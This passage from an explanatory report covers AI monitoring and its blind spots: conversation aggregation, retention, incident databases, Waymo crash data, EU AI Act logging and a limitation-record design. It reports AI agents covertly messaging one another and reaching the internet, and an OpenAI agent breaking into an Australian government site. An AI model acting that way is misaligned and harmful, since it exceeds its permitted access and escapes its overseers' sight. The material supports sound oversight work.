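Analysts see the groups of conversations and their sizes. In Tamkin and colleagues' example, processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system recovered the categories with 94% accuracy.

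Aggregating conversations can reveal things that no single conversation would. Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and flagged only 31% of one group of unrestricted role-play conversations. The comparison with the classifiers treated another Claude model's ratings as correct, so it would not have found errors that both made.

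Clio is much less useful for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify a single case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent. If the minimum group size were 50, a dozen conversations about a dangerous subject would either be left out of the results or be placed in a larger group with a harmless title.

The denominator for the published results includes only people using the free and Pro versions of Claude's website and app. It excludes business customers, companies that connect their own software to Claude, and customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. Findings about users such as students and hobbyists may therefore not apply to AI agents used by a bank.

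When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to individual accounts. These runs also include some traffic from customers' own software. Some of the privacy protections that Anthropic describes for research therefore do not apply to its safety work, and a safety team using the research version would lose much of its ability to investigate. A company that cites such a system as evidence of both privacy and safety should state which settings it used for each.

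In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside teams use it, including one from METR. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions but received only grouped results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that badly worded questions can put conversations into misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

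Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong. Its labels can also exaggerate, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so Anthropic advises against using the groups to make strong claims about how common a harm is. A worrying label is a reason for a safety team to examine the conversations. If the team cannot examine them, it cannot tell whether the label reflects a real problem or a badly worded question.

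Aggregation may not fully protect privacy either. Auditors from Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that private medical information could leak from a local copy of Clio in tests with artificial patients.

### Limited retention

Deleting records after a fixed period reduces the amount an intruder could steal and keeps the full detail of recent events, but some problems are discovered only after the relevant records are gone. The dates in OpenAI's August report make it possible to test different retention periods. The test assumes that OpenAI had been deleting its records on a fixed schedule and stopped all deletion on 19 July, the day of the alert that led to a full response.

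| Records kept for | Oldest records left on 19 July | Early signs already deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 June | The agents' first file in the package store (20 April), their first message to one another (12 May) and their first use of the store to reach the internet (26 May) |
| 60 days | 20 May | The first file and the first message |
| 90 days | 20 April | None, but the first file's record would have been due for deletion that day |

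With a 30-day limit, OpenAI could still have reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face. It could not have established when agents began leaving messages for one another, or that they first did so in training runs while looking for missing files. A company that knew only about the July tests might fix those tests and leave the training unchanged, which could allow a repeat.

Searching a longer monitoring gap after the fact requires keeping transcripts for longer. If Anthropic had kept its contractors' transcripts for only 90 days, it could have searched at most about three months of its 11-month classifier gap. If a customer's agreement rules out any retention, there is nothing to search afterwards, so misuse that the live classifiers miss will probably stay undetected.

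The document company could keep different records for different lengths of time, subject to any minimum period set by law. It might keep session counts, software versions and records of whether each classifier ran for several years, since these reveal relatively little about customers. It could delete the contents of most sessions after 90 days, keep a small random sample for longer under tighter access, and let any member of the response team halt deletion as soon as a serious alert arrives. If a customer then complained about a lost contract on day 120, the company could show that its classifier had run on the session and which version it was, but it could show which file the agent had deleted only if the session was in the sample.

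## What incident databases and official registries miss

People outside an AI company rarely see its logs, so they learn about failures mainly from public incident databases and official registries. Volunteers and research bodies compile the databases, mostly from the news. Regulators keep the registries, to which companies in certain industries must report. The number of entries in either is a poor guide to how much harm has occurred.

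### How an event becomes a public record

An incident has to pass through six filters before it appears in a public database, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The contract that the document company's agent deleted could drop out at any of them:

1. Detection: the customer may not look for the contract until next year.
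2. Attribution: the customer may notice that it has gone and blame a colleague.
3. Recording: nobody may write the loss down, or the company may delete the record.
4. Reporting: the customer may accept a refund and tell nobody else.
5. Capture: a local newspaper may run the story in a language that the database's contributors don't read.
6. Scope: the editors may decide that one lost file is not a harm under their definition.

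Differences in the chance of passing each filter compound. Suppose one kind of incident has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and another has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the second. If the two kinds were equally common, the first would have about 34 times as many entries.

Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related events, such as a fatal driverless car crash, to reach incident databases most easily. At the other extreme, they describe a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

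Incidents that do reach the databases often lack the information needed to explain them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered. It gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, which the database entry attributed to "distributional bias" based on news coverage. A news story about the lost contract would probably not include the trace, so readers could not tell whether the agent had misread the file or followed a bad instruction. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops also listed poor sharing of incident information among the obstacles to monitoring.

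### Two databases built on news

The AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are among the best-known public collections of AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Monitor. The table draws on Mengesha and colleagues' comparison of the two.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions from volunteers, mostly news articles | Groups of news articles about the same event, from a news-tracking platform |
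| Inclusion rule | An alleged harm or near-harm that implicates an AI system | An event in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a set of harms; hazards, which could plausibly lead to one, are a separate category |
| Who applies the rule | Human editors | Language models |
| Entries in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Typical counting error | One entry may cover many incidents | One incident may have many entries |

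The Monitor has about six times as many incidents, partly because of how it groups articles. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may record a new incident when an article about a lawsuit appears a month after the first report. It also picks up articles about trends rather than particular events.

The AI Incident Database's 123 named contributors supplied 84% of all submissions, so the count could fall if a few of them lost interest. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) also report in *From Incidents to Insights* that nearly all the articles are in English and that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report. The number of articles attached to an incident does not indicate how much attention it received, because one prolific contributor often submits many of them.

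Well-known companies probably attract more entries than obscure ones with similar problems. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook each accounted for about 6% of the incidents in the database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors, cautions that news-based databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. The 2025 paper also warns that reviewers classify incidents differently, and recommends regular audits of the databases' quality.

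Because both databases rely on the news, a capture-recapture estimate of the incidents that both missed would be too low.

### Why a count can rise without more harm

The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of AI use, times the rate of harm per use, times the share of harm that reaches the database. If use doubles and that share rises by half, the count triples even though the rate of harm hasn't changed.

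Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the OECD Monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries that each described a large group of cases accounted for nearly all of that increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so a company's decision to publish a statistic could look like a sudden rise in harm.

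The researchers then estimated the totals from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published figures. They put the number of relevant conversations at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million had a poor response. Total harm rose by about two-thirds, while the share of conversations with a poor response fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots, and in their own simulation the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen was only 59%. Even so, these estimates are more informative than the rise in entries from 8 to 77.

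Comparing two periods can remove some of the bias. If a database captures 2% of incidents in both years, a doubled count means that incidents doubled. But press interest in AI has varied, and a prominent lawsuit probably leads journalists to look for similar cases.

### Medical devices

Official registries have an advantage over news-based databases because the law requires someone to report incidents. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they recurred. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

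*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Many of these reports lacked basic facts, which were missing more often than in reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
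| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The 73% may be too high. The numbers of blank and "no information" entries that Babic and colleagues give for that field add up to 65%.)

The missing locations matter more for AI than for most equipment. A diagnostic model may work well for patients like those in its training data and badly for those at another hospital, but an analyst who doesn't know where the failures occurred can't look for that pattern. Some of the gaps can't be filled. In one report the manufacturer said that the user had refused to help investigate, and in another that nobody had answered its messages.

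The reports are also concentrated in two products, which account for 63% of the 943. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples accounts for 319, and a blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounts for 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, which is inconsistent with their own table, where the four most reported types of product account for 82%.

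These two products may have more reports because they have many more users, and Babic and colleagues suggest that their manufacturers may also be unusually diligent about reporting. The reports therefore don't show that these products are the most dangerous. Similarly, a device with no reports may be safe, little used or made by a company that reports less. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* also found the database as a whole unsuitable for measuring how common any type of event is.

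The categories also fit AI poorly. The database classifies each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91% of the AI reports were malfunctions. A model that gradually becomes less accurate as its patients change may go unreported because it has not obviously malfunctioned on any particular day. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and the caller did not attribute the death to the device in either report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses a separate coding scheme with 27 top-level categories of device problem, only one of which is for software, so a frozen screen and a biased diagnosis could get the same code at that level.

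### Waymo and human drivers

A registry is much more useful when someone also publishes how much the system is used. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the number of miles its cars drive. Outsiders can combine this with the crash reports it must file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

Crash records are more complete for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Waymo has had to report even trivial contact that caused damage, and its cars' sensors detect most of it. Human drivers often settle minor crashes without calling the police, and NHTSA estimates that about 32% of their injury crashes never reach police records.

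In its safety data hub, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for crashes missing from police records. If those records contain only 68% of injury crashes, dividing the recorded number by 0.68 gives an estimate of the true number. After this correction, human drivers had an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo had 0.67 per million miles, 82% fewer, over 271.3 million miles to June 2026.

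The table shows how far that result depends on the correction. Only the 32% row is Waymo's own.

| Assumed share of human injury crashes missing from police records | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.56 | 74% |
| 20% | 3.20 | 79% |
| 32% | 3.77 | 82% |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% |

No plausible correction for under-reporting reverses the conclusion. Even without one, the two rates would be equal only if Waymo had left out about three-quarters of its own injury crashes. The correction matters more where the difference between the rates is smaller. In Los Angeles, the reduction is 65% with the correction and 49% without it. Waymo applies the national estimate of under-reporting in every city, although it acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location.

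Waymo's airbag figures are a useful check because Waymo did not correct the human data for those crashes. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. This also partly answers another objection, that driverless cars often travel empty and so carry fewer people who could be injured.

Comparisons of minor crashes are far less reliable. In an earlier Waymo study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues considered two estimates of how often human drivers in San Francisco have a crash of any severity. The estimate from corrected police records was 10.49 crashes per million miles. The other, from a study that fitted sensors to cars mostly used for ride-hailing, was 64.9. A company could look worse than human drivers or far better, depending on which benchmark it chose. Kusano and colleagues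 called their results for these crashes inconclusive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed company reports of crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, rather than raising the count of human drivers' crashes. IIHS judged only 22% of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 serious enough to keep, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

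This method depends on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar standard to the companies' written descriptions, and the model kept 26.8% of them. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61%. The descriptions are also incomplete. The model rejected 18% of the crashes for which the company had ticked a box to show that an airbag went off, because the description never mentioned the airbag.

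Jang also found that companies fill in the same form differently. To record that no human was driving, Waymo enters "None" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered a code for a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "None" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity. Only the operator's own car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was towed, because a driverless car that cannot restart itself needs a tow even if it is barely scratched.

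Reporting rules can also change partway through a data series. NHTSA amended its reporting order, effective June 2025 (Waymo, 2025). According to IIHS, the new damage threshold is closer to the one for human drivers, so companies no longer have to report some minor incidents. A fall in reported crashes after that date could come from the new rule. The revised form also omitted the postcode of the crash until NHTSA restored it that September.

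### Reporting deadlines and the Medicare breach

Registries like these exist for cars and medical devices, but legislators have only recently begun to require reports about AI systems in general. The table compares three of these laws. The dates and main deadlines for the two US states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
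| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026 for most systems, under the Act as passed |

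In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, so providers should check which date now applies to their products.

The two state laws and the EU law will probably add little to public databases. Mengesha and colleagues note that the state laws cover only a handful of developers and a narrow set of events, such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and that neither requires public disclosure. Reports under the EU law go to national authorities, which have no duty to publish or combine them.

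A deadline also limits only part of the delay, as a breach in Australia shows. In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

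| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's staff noticing it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

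The government announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Even measuring the delay accurately requires careful records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the time from breach to notification at 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Using the same country's calendar for both dates gives 83 days.

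About two-thirds of those 83 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, which it found by searching billions of past runs. The legal deadlines in California and Europe start only when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. If a 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, 57 days after the breach. The report would have gone to a regulator, and a foreign agency might have had to wait for the regulator or the company to pass it on.

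OpenAI attributed the month between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken report would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning in August and the details later. Article 73 explicitly allows an incomplete first report. OpenAI also emailed its notification to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it until the following afternoon.

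Services Australia had not detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to do so (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Without OpenAI's search, the breach would probably not have passed the first of the six filters. Anyone who counted AI intrusions at the end of August would have missed it, and correcting for late reports would have helped only if earlier delays had been similar.

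### What a count can support without a denominator

Registries are good evidence that a type of harm exists. The Medicare breach alone shows that an AI agent can break into a government website while looking for statistics. Once researchers have removed duplicates and checked the allegations, the number of confirmed cases is also a minimum for the true total.

A registry can also show what share of reported incidents are of each type. Jang compared these shares for crashes in order to include operators that publish no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. But a share can fall because other crashes became more common. If a fleet has 10 single-vehicle crashes out of 100 one year and 10 out of 200 the next, the share halves although the number is unchanged. Mileage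 is needed to tell whether single-vehicle crashes are actually less frequent. IIHS had it for Waymo and found that the company's cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers.

Estimating rates and trends requires a denominator and some idea of how reporting has changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the evidence is too thin, for example when experts' plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. The company often already has the missing denominator. IIHS counted 50 crashes by Cruise vehicles serious enough to report to the police, but NHTSA does not require operators to disclose their mileage and Cruise did not volunteer it. IIHS therefore could not determine whether Cruise's cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

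## How organisations record and weigh blind spots

An organisation that finds a gap in its monitoring has to decide whom to tell and which of its earlier claims it can still make. The EU AI Act gives little guidance on either. It requires companies to log and monitor high-risk AI systems, but it does not require them to state what their monitoring cannot detect.

### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

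A system is high-risk if the Act's Annex III lists its purpose, such as ranking job applicants, or if it is part of certain products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The document company's agent would probably not be high-risk unless a customer used it for a listed purpose. The table summarises the four articles that matter most for monitoring, based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and *Article 19*, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* and *Article 72*.

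| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life, including events relevant to spotting risks and to later monitoring |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Monitor it according to its instructions, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk |
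| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed three of these articles. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products.

The amendments did not postpone Article 72, which still applies from August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that duties the amendments do not change keep their original dates. Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system start only then. The Act will cover most systems already on sale by that date only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities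 must comply by August 2030 in any case.

A company could meet all four duties and still have large blind spots. Article 12 gives a minimum list of things to log only for remote biometric identification systems. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. For other systems the provider largely decides which events are relevant, so a provider that never considered wrongful deletion a risk might log nothing about it. The six-month minimum is also shorter than some gaps, including Anthropic's 11-month one.

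A complete log can also omit what went wrong between the system and its users. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from nominal human oversight. A log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may show that a manager clicked "approve", but not whether the manager had seen the list of files.

None of the four articles requires a provider or deployer to list such gaps. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the Article 72 monitoring plan, including a template, and could add a section on gaps. The amendments also give companies an indirect reason to keep a list, because the EU's AI Office can now fine a company that gives it incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The Office mainly supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying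 model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. A developer that reported 99% coverage to the Office without mentioning a service it knew to be unmonitored would risk a fine.

Technical standards may eventually supply some of the detail. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* summarises it as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. A draft European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to it. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers how to choose which events to log, logging for post-market monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. Neither summary mentions a statement of what the logs leave out, although the instructions for use would be a natural place for one.

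Both standards were unfinished in June 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and EN 18229-1 was at the earlier enquiry stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists ISO/IEC 24970 under the year 2026. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a record of an earlier draft, gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, tested methods and even common terms for AI monitoring as still emerging. A company that wants to record its blind spots will therefore have to design much of the format itself.

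### The precedent from banking

Bank regulators have been working on a similar problem since the financial crisis that began in 2007, which showed that banks' computer systems could not give them an adequate picture of their risks. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published a set of principles for risk data called BCBS 239. Three of them resemble the qualities that monitoring data needs:

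- Completeness: a bank should capture all material risk data across the whole group, and identify and explain any exceptions.
- Accuracy: the data should be reliable enough for normal times and for a crisis, and the bank should combine them largely automatically to reduce errors.
- Timeliness: the bank should produce up-to-date figures quickly, with the exact speed depending on how fast the risk can change.

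Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 239* reproduces the wording on accuracy, and Collibra's *How to achieve data quality excellence for BCBS 239* reproduces the wording on timeliness. The completeness principle comes closest to requiring banks to record blind spots, because they have to explain what their figures leave out.

The largest banks had until the start of 2016 to comply with the Basel Committee's principles for risk data aggregation, but few did. A March 2017 review found that only one fully complied, according to A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory*. In 2018 the European Central Bank found that no bank in its own sample fully complied. Its *Report on the Thematic Review* attributed this mainly to a lack of clarity about who was responsible. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*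 (2023) found that 2 of 31 banks fully complied in 2022, and that no principle was fully in place at every bank.

Most banks were at least largely compliant by then, so these results are better than they look. But average ratings for timeliness and report accuracy had fallen since 2019, and the completeness rating had barely changed. The Committee notes that supervisors in some countries had begun inspecting banks more closely, which may explain part of the fall.

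The review also found that banks' programmes were often underfunded and that boards gave them too little attention. Several banks lacked complete data lineage, which made defects harder to find. *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) still described obstacles, 13 years after the Committee published the principles. An AI company that adopts a policy of recording its blind spots but gives nobody the time or authority to do it should expect a similar result.

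### What goes into a limitation record

A limitation record is an entry, kept up to date, that states what monitoring cannot capture and which conclusions that affects. Practitioners seem to favour keeping such records. Owotogbe and colleagues asked practitioners about 43 audit requirements, including justifying anything an audit excludes, listing known limitations of the data and keeping a prioritised record of unresolved concerns. Respondents strongly supported 41 of the requirements and supported the other two. However, only about 8% of those invited replied, and they may have cared more about auditing than those who did not.

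Suppose the document company launches an overnight service on 3 August 2026. Customers leave large jobs for the agent and collect the results in the morning. The company's safety classifier flags wrongful deletions, but the overnight service never calls it. An analyst discovers this on 12 October, and the company writes the following record.

| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the overnight service |
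|---|---|---|
| What is unseen | The activity or type of failure, and why monitoring misses it | Wrongful deletions in overnight jobs, because the service does not call the classifier |
| Since when | Start and end dates, and the evidence for them | From launch on 3 August; still open on 12 October |
| Activity affected | A number and a share, from a source other than the monitor | 40,000 of 800,000 sessions to 11 October, or 5%, from billing |
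| Likely direction of error | Whether the published figures are probably too high or too low, and why | Too low: overnight jobs involve bigger folders, and no customer is watching |
| Conclusions that depend on it | Every claim that might change | "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions has a wrongful deletion"; "We detect wrongful deletions within a day" |
| Substitute check | What the company is doing instead, and the result so far | Reviewers read 600 random overnight sessions and found no wrongful deletion |
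| Owner | One named person with the authority to act | The head of the overnight service, who can pause it |
| Review date | A date, and any events that should bring it forward | 26 October, or sooner if the model, the classifier or the number of overnight jobs changes |

The start date is easy to establish here because the service never had a classifier. When monitoring breaks partway through, the company may know only when it noticed the failure. It should then date the gap from the last time it can show that monitoring worked, such as the last successful planted test, because monitoring could have failed at any time after that.

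The direction of error matters most for trends. As customers move their jobs to the overnight service, the company will find fewer wrongful deletions per session even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Someone who sees only the 5% figure might assume that the gap makes the count slightly too low but doesn't affect the trend.

A substitute check is less useful if it is likely to fail in the same way as the missing monitor. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the company had asked the classifier's underlying model to read the 600 sessions, a clean result would be weak evidence that they contained no deletions of the kind that model tends to miss.

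The owner has to be someone who can act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should trigger a decision and how to escalate it.

The review needs triggers as well as a date because evidence can suddenly go out of date. Pan and colleagues treat the evidence for an AI system's reliability as expired once the system's model, document collection or tools change. If the company replaces the agent's model on 20 October, the 600 clean sessions provide little evidence of how the new model behaves.

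### Three ways to weigh a gap

The company can first calculate how many wrongful deletions the gap could contain. Suppose the classifier's flags led reviewers to 38 wrongful deletions in the 760,000 sessions it scored, and assume for simplicity that it missed none. If the company knew nothing about the 40,000 overnight sessions, the total could be anywhere from 38 to 40,038, or between about 1 in 21,000 sessions and 1 in 20. By the rule of three, the 600 clean sessions put the upper limit for the overnight service at 0.5%, or 200 wrongful deletions. The upper limit for all sessions is then 238 in 800,000, or about 1 in 3,400.

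Numerical bounds work well for rates, but many claims, such as "We detect wrongful deletions within a day", are not about rates. Others rest on several kinds of evidence that nobody can sensibly add up, like test results, user reports and an outside inspection.

Many medical guideline panels use GRADE to rate their confidence in the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then lowers the grade if the studies had serious flaws, if their results conflict, if the evidence is indirect (for example, from a different kind of patient), if the estimates are imprecise, or if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished. It can also raise the grade of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

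GRADE's designers built it for medical treatments, but monitoring has close equivalents of all five problems:

- A detector whose sensitivity nobody has measured is like a badly run study.
- Evidence conflicts when user reports rise while classifier flags fall.
- Evidence is indirect when a company judges overnight jobs by how the agent behaves during the day.
- Evidence is imprecise when the bounds are wide.
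- Incidents that teams keep to themselves are like unpublished trials.

The document company might first rate its confidence in its claim about wrongful deletions as "high", because it has checked counts for 95% of sessions. It might then lower the rating by one grade because overnight jobs differ from daytime ones, and by another because 600 sessions leave a wide range. Its confidence would then be "low" for all sessions but still "high" for the daytime service alone, so it would have to choose which of the two claims to make.

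A grade is easy to understand but doesn't show how large the error could be. If the grade is "low", the true rate could be twice the published one or a hundred times as high. Two careful people could also choose different grades, so the company should publish its reasons for each reduction and put any numerical bound it has beside the grade.

An assurance case is a structured argument in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. It also lists defeaters, meaning anything that could undermine the argument. A defeater might show that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that sound evidence does not support the claim.

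The company's main claim might be that customers can safely let the agent delete files without approving each deletion. Three smaller claims support it:

1. The agent rarely deletes the wrong file.
2. The company detects wrongful deletions within a day.
3. Backups can restore any file for 14 days.

For overnight jobs, the missing classifier weakens the first claim and invalidates the second. The third is still true, but a backup only helps if someone notices the loss within 14 days. The argument for letting the agent delete files overnight therefore fails unless customers reliably notice missing files themselves. The 5% figure doesn't show this, because it measures the share of sessions affected by the gap, not how much protection those sessions lost.

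The people who write assurance cases usually want the system approved, so they may list only defeaters they can answer. An assurance case also doesn't give a probability that its main claim is true. Pan and colleagues propose a version that includes measurements, the conditions under which the claim holds and the changes that would require new evidence. With this version, the company would at least know when to reopen the argument.

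*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, combines grades with structured arguments. It proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, where no claim has support, to T5, where trust holds through managed changes to the system. A level applies only to one system in a specified setting, with a specified body of evidence. A company could not apply its daytime service's level to an overnight service with different jobs and no classifier. The levels are intended for comparison and planning, not certification.

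### Restating, downgrading or withdrawing a claim

After weighing the gap, the company has to decide what it can still claim. The table shows how that decision depends on the substitute check, using the example claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions has a wrongful deletion. The limits are at 95% confidence.

| Result of the check on overnight sessions | Wrongful deletions overnight | What happens to the claim |
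|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read 3,000 and find none | Up to about 40 | It stands, just: at most 78 in 800,000 |
| Reviewers read 600 and find none | Up to about 200 | The company restates it as fewer than 1 in 3,000 |
| No check is possible because the traces are gone | Anywhere from 0 to 40,000 | The company withdraws it for the whole product and keeps it for the daytime service |
| Reviewers read 600 and find 6 | Probably about 400, and at least 150 | The company withdraws it as false and publishes an estimate of about 1 in 1,800 |

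With 600 clean sessions, the company could write: "From 3 August to 11 October, fewer than 1 in 3,000 sessions had a wrongful deletion. Our classifier did not run on 5% of sessions, so for those we relied on a sample of 600." It should put this wherever it published the original claim, since customers who read that claim may never see a correction elsewhere. Reading another 2,400 overnight sessions might let the company restore the original claim, which would probably be worth a few weeks of reviewers' time.

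Organisations should sometimes keep a claim's wording but lower their confidence in it. Suppose the company had also said that wrongful deletions had not become more common since the spring. The overnight service did not exist in the spring, so the company has nothing to compare it with. It could keep the statement, lower its confidence from moderate to low, and give the reason. Anthropic similarly revised its February risk rating after it found its classifier gap.

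An organisation that withdraws a number can still use the evidence behind it. Complaints from overnight customers, for example, can show how deletions go wrong. Pan and colleagues similarly classify causes using incident reports that have no denominator.

### When a gap should stop a deployment

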